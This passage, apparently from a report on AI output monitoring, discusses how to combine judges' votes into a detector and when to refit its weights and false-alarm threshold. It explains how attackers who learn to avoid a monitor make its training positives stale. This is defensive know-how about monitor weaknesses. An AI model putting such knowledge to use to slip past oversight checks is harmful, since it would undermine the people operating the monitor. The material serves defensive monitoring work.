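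Some evidence also supports simple rules when the data change. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that chooses among plain majority voting and three more elaborate ways of using judges' votes. They trained it on comparisons of responses. When they then gave it 100 labelled examples from each of eight new datasets about factual accuracy, it chose plain majority voting every time. Chauhan and colleagues' rules transferred fairly well between datasets, but those datasets contained the same kind of task, and nobody was trying to evade detection.

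But a simple rule also goes out of date if nobody updates it. Equal weights caused much of the simple sum's fall from 46% to 6%. A more flexible rule refitted on recent attacks would have easily beaten that sum.

The better argument for a weighted sum is that the operator can refit it quickly. Fitting two weights takes about 30 positives. In the running example, at the 0.1% limit, reviewers confirm that many positives in about 650,000 outputs. Collecting enough positives for a kernel rule that needs 500 would take 11 million outputs, and by then many of the labels would come from methods that attackers had abandoned.

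The monitor's false-alarm threshold and its weights also need updating at different times. The operator can reset the threshold every week from unlabelled traffic, and should do so whenever harmless traffic changes, for example when a product launches in a new language. The operator can wait to refit the weights until there are a few dozen new positives. If those all come from the monitor's own flags, the new weights will reflect only the attackers it already catches, not those who have learned to avoid it. Some positives must therefore come from random checks below the threshold and from testers who try to evade the current version.
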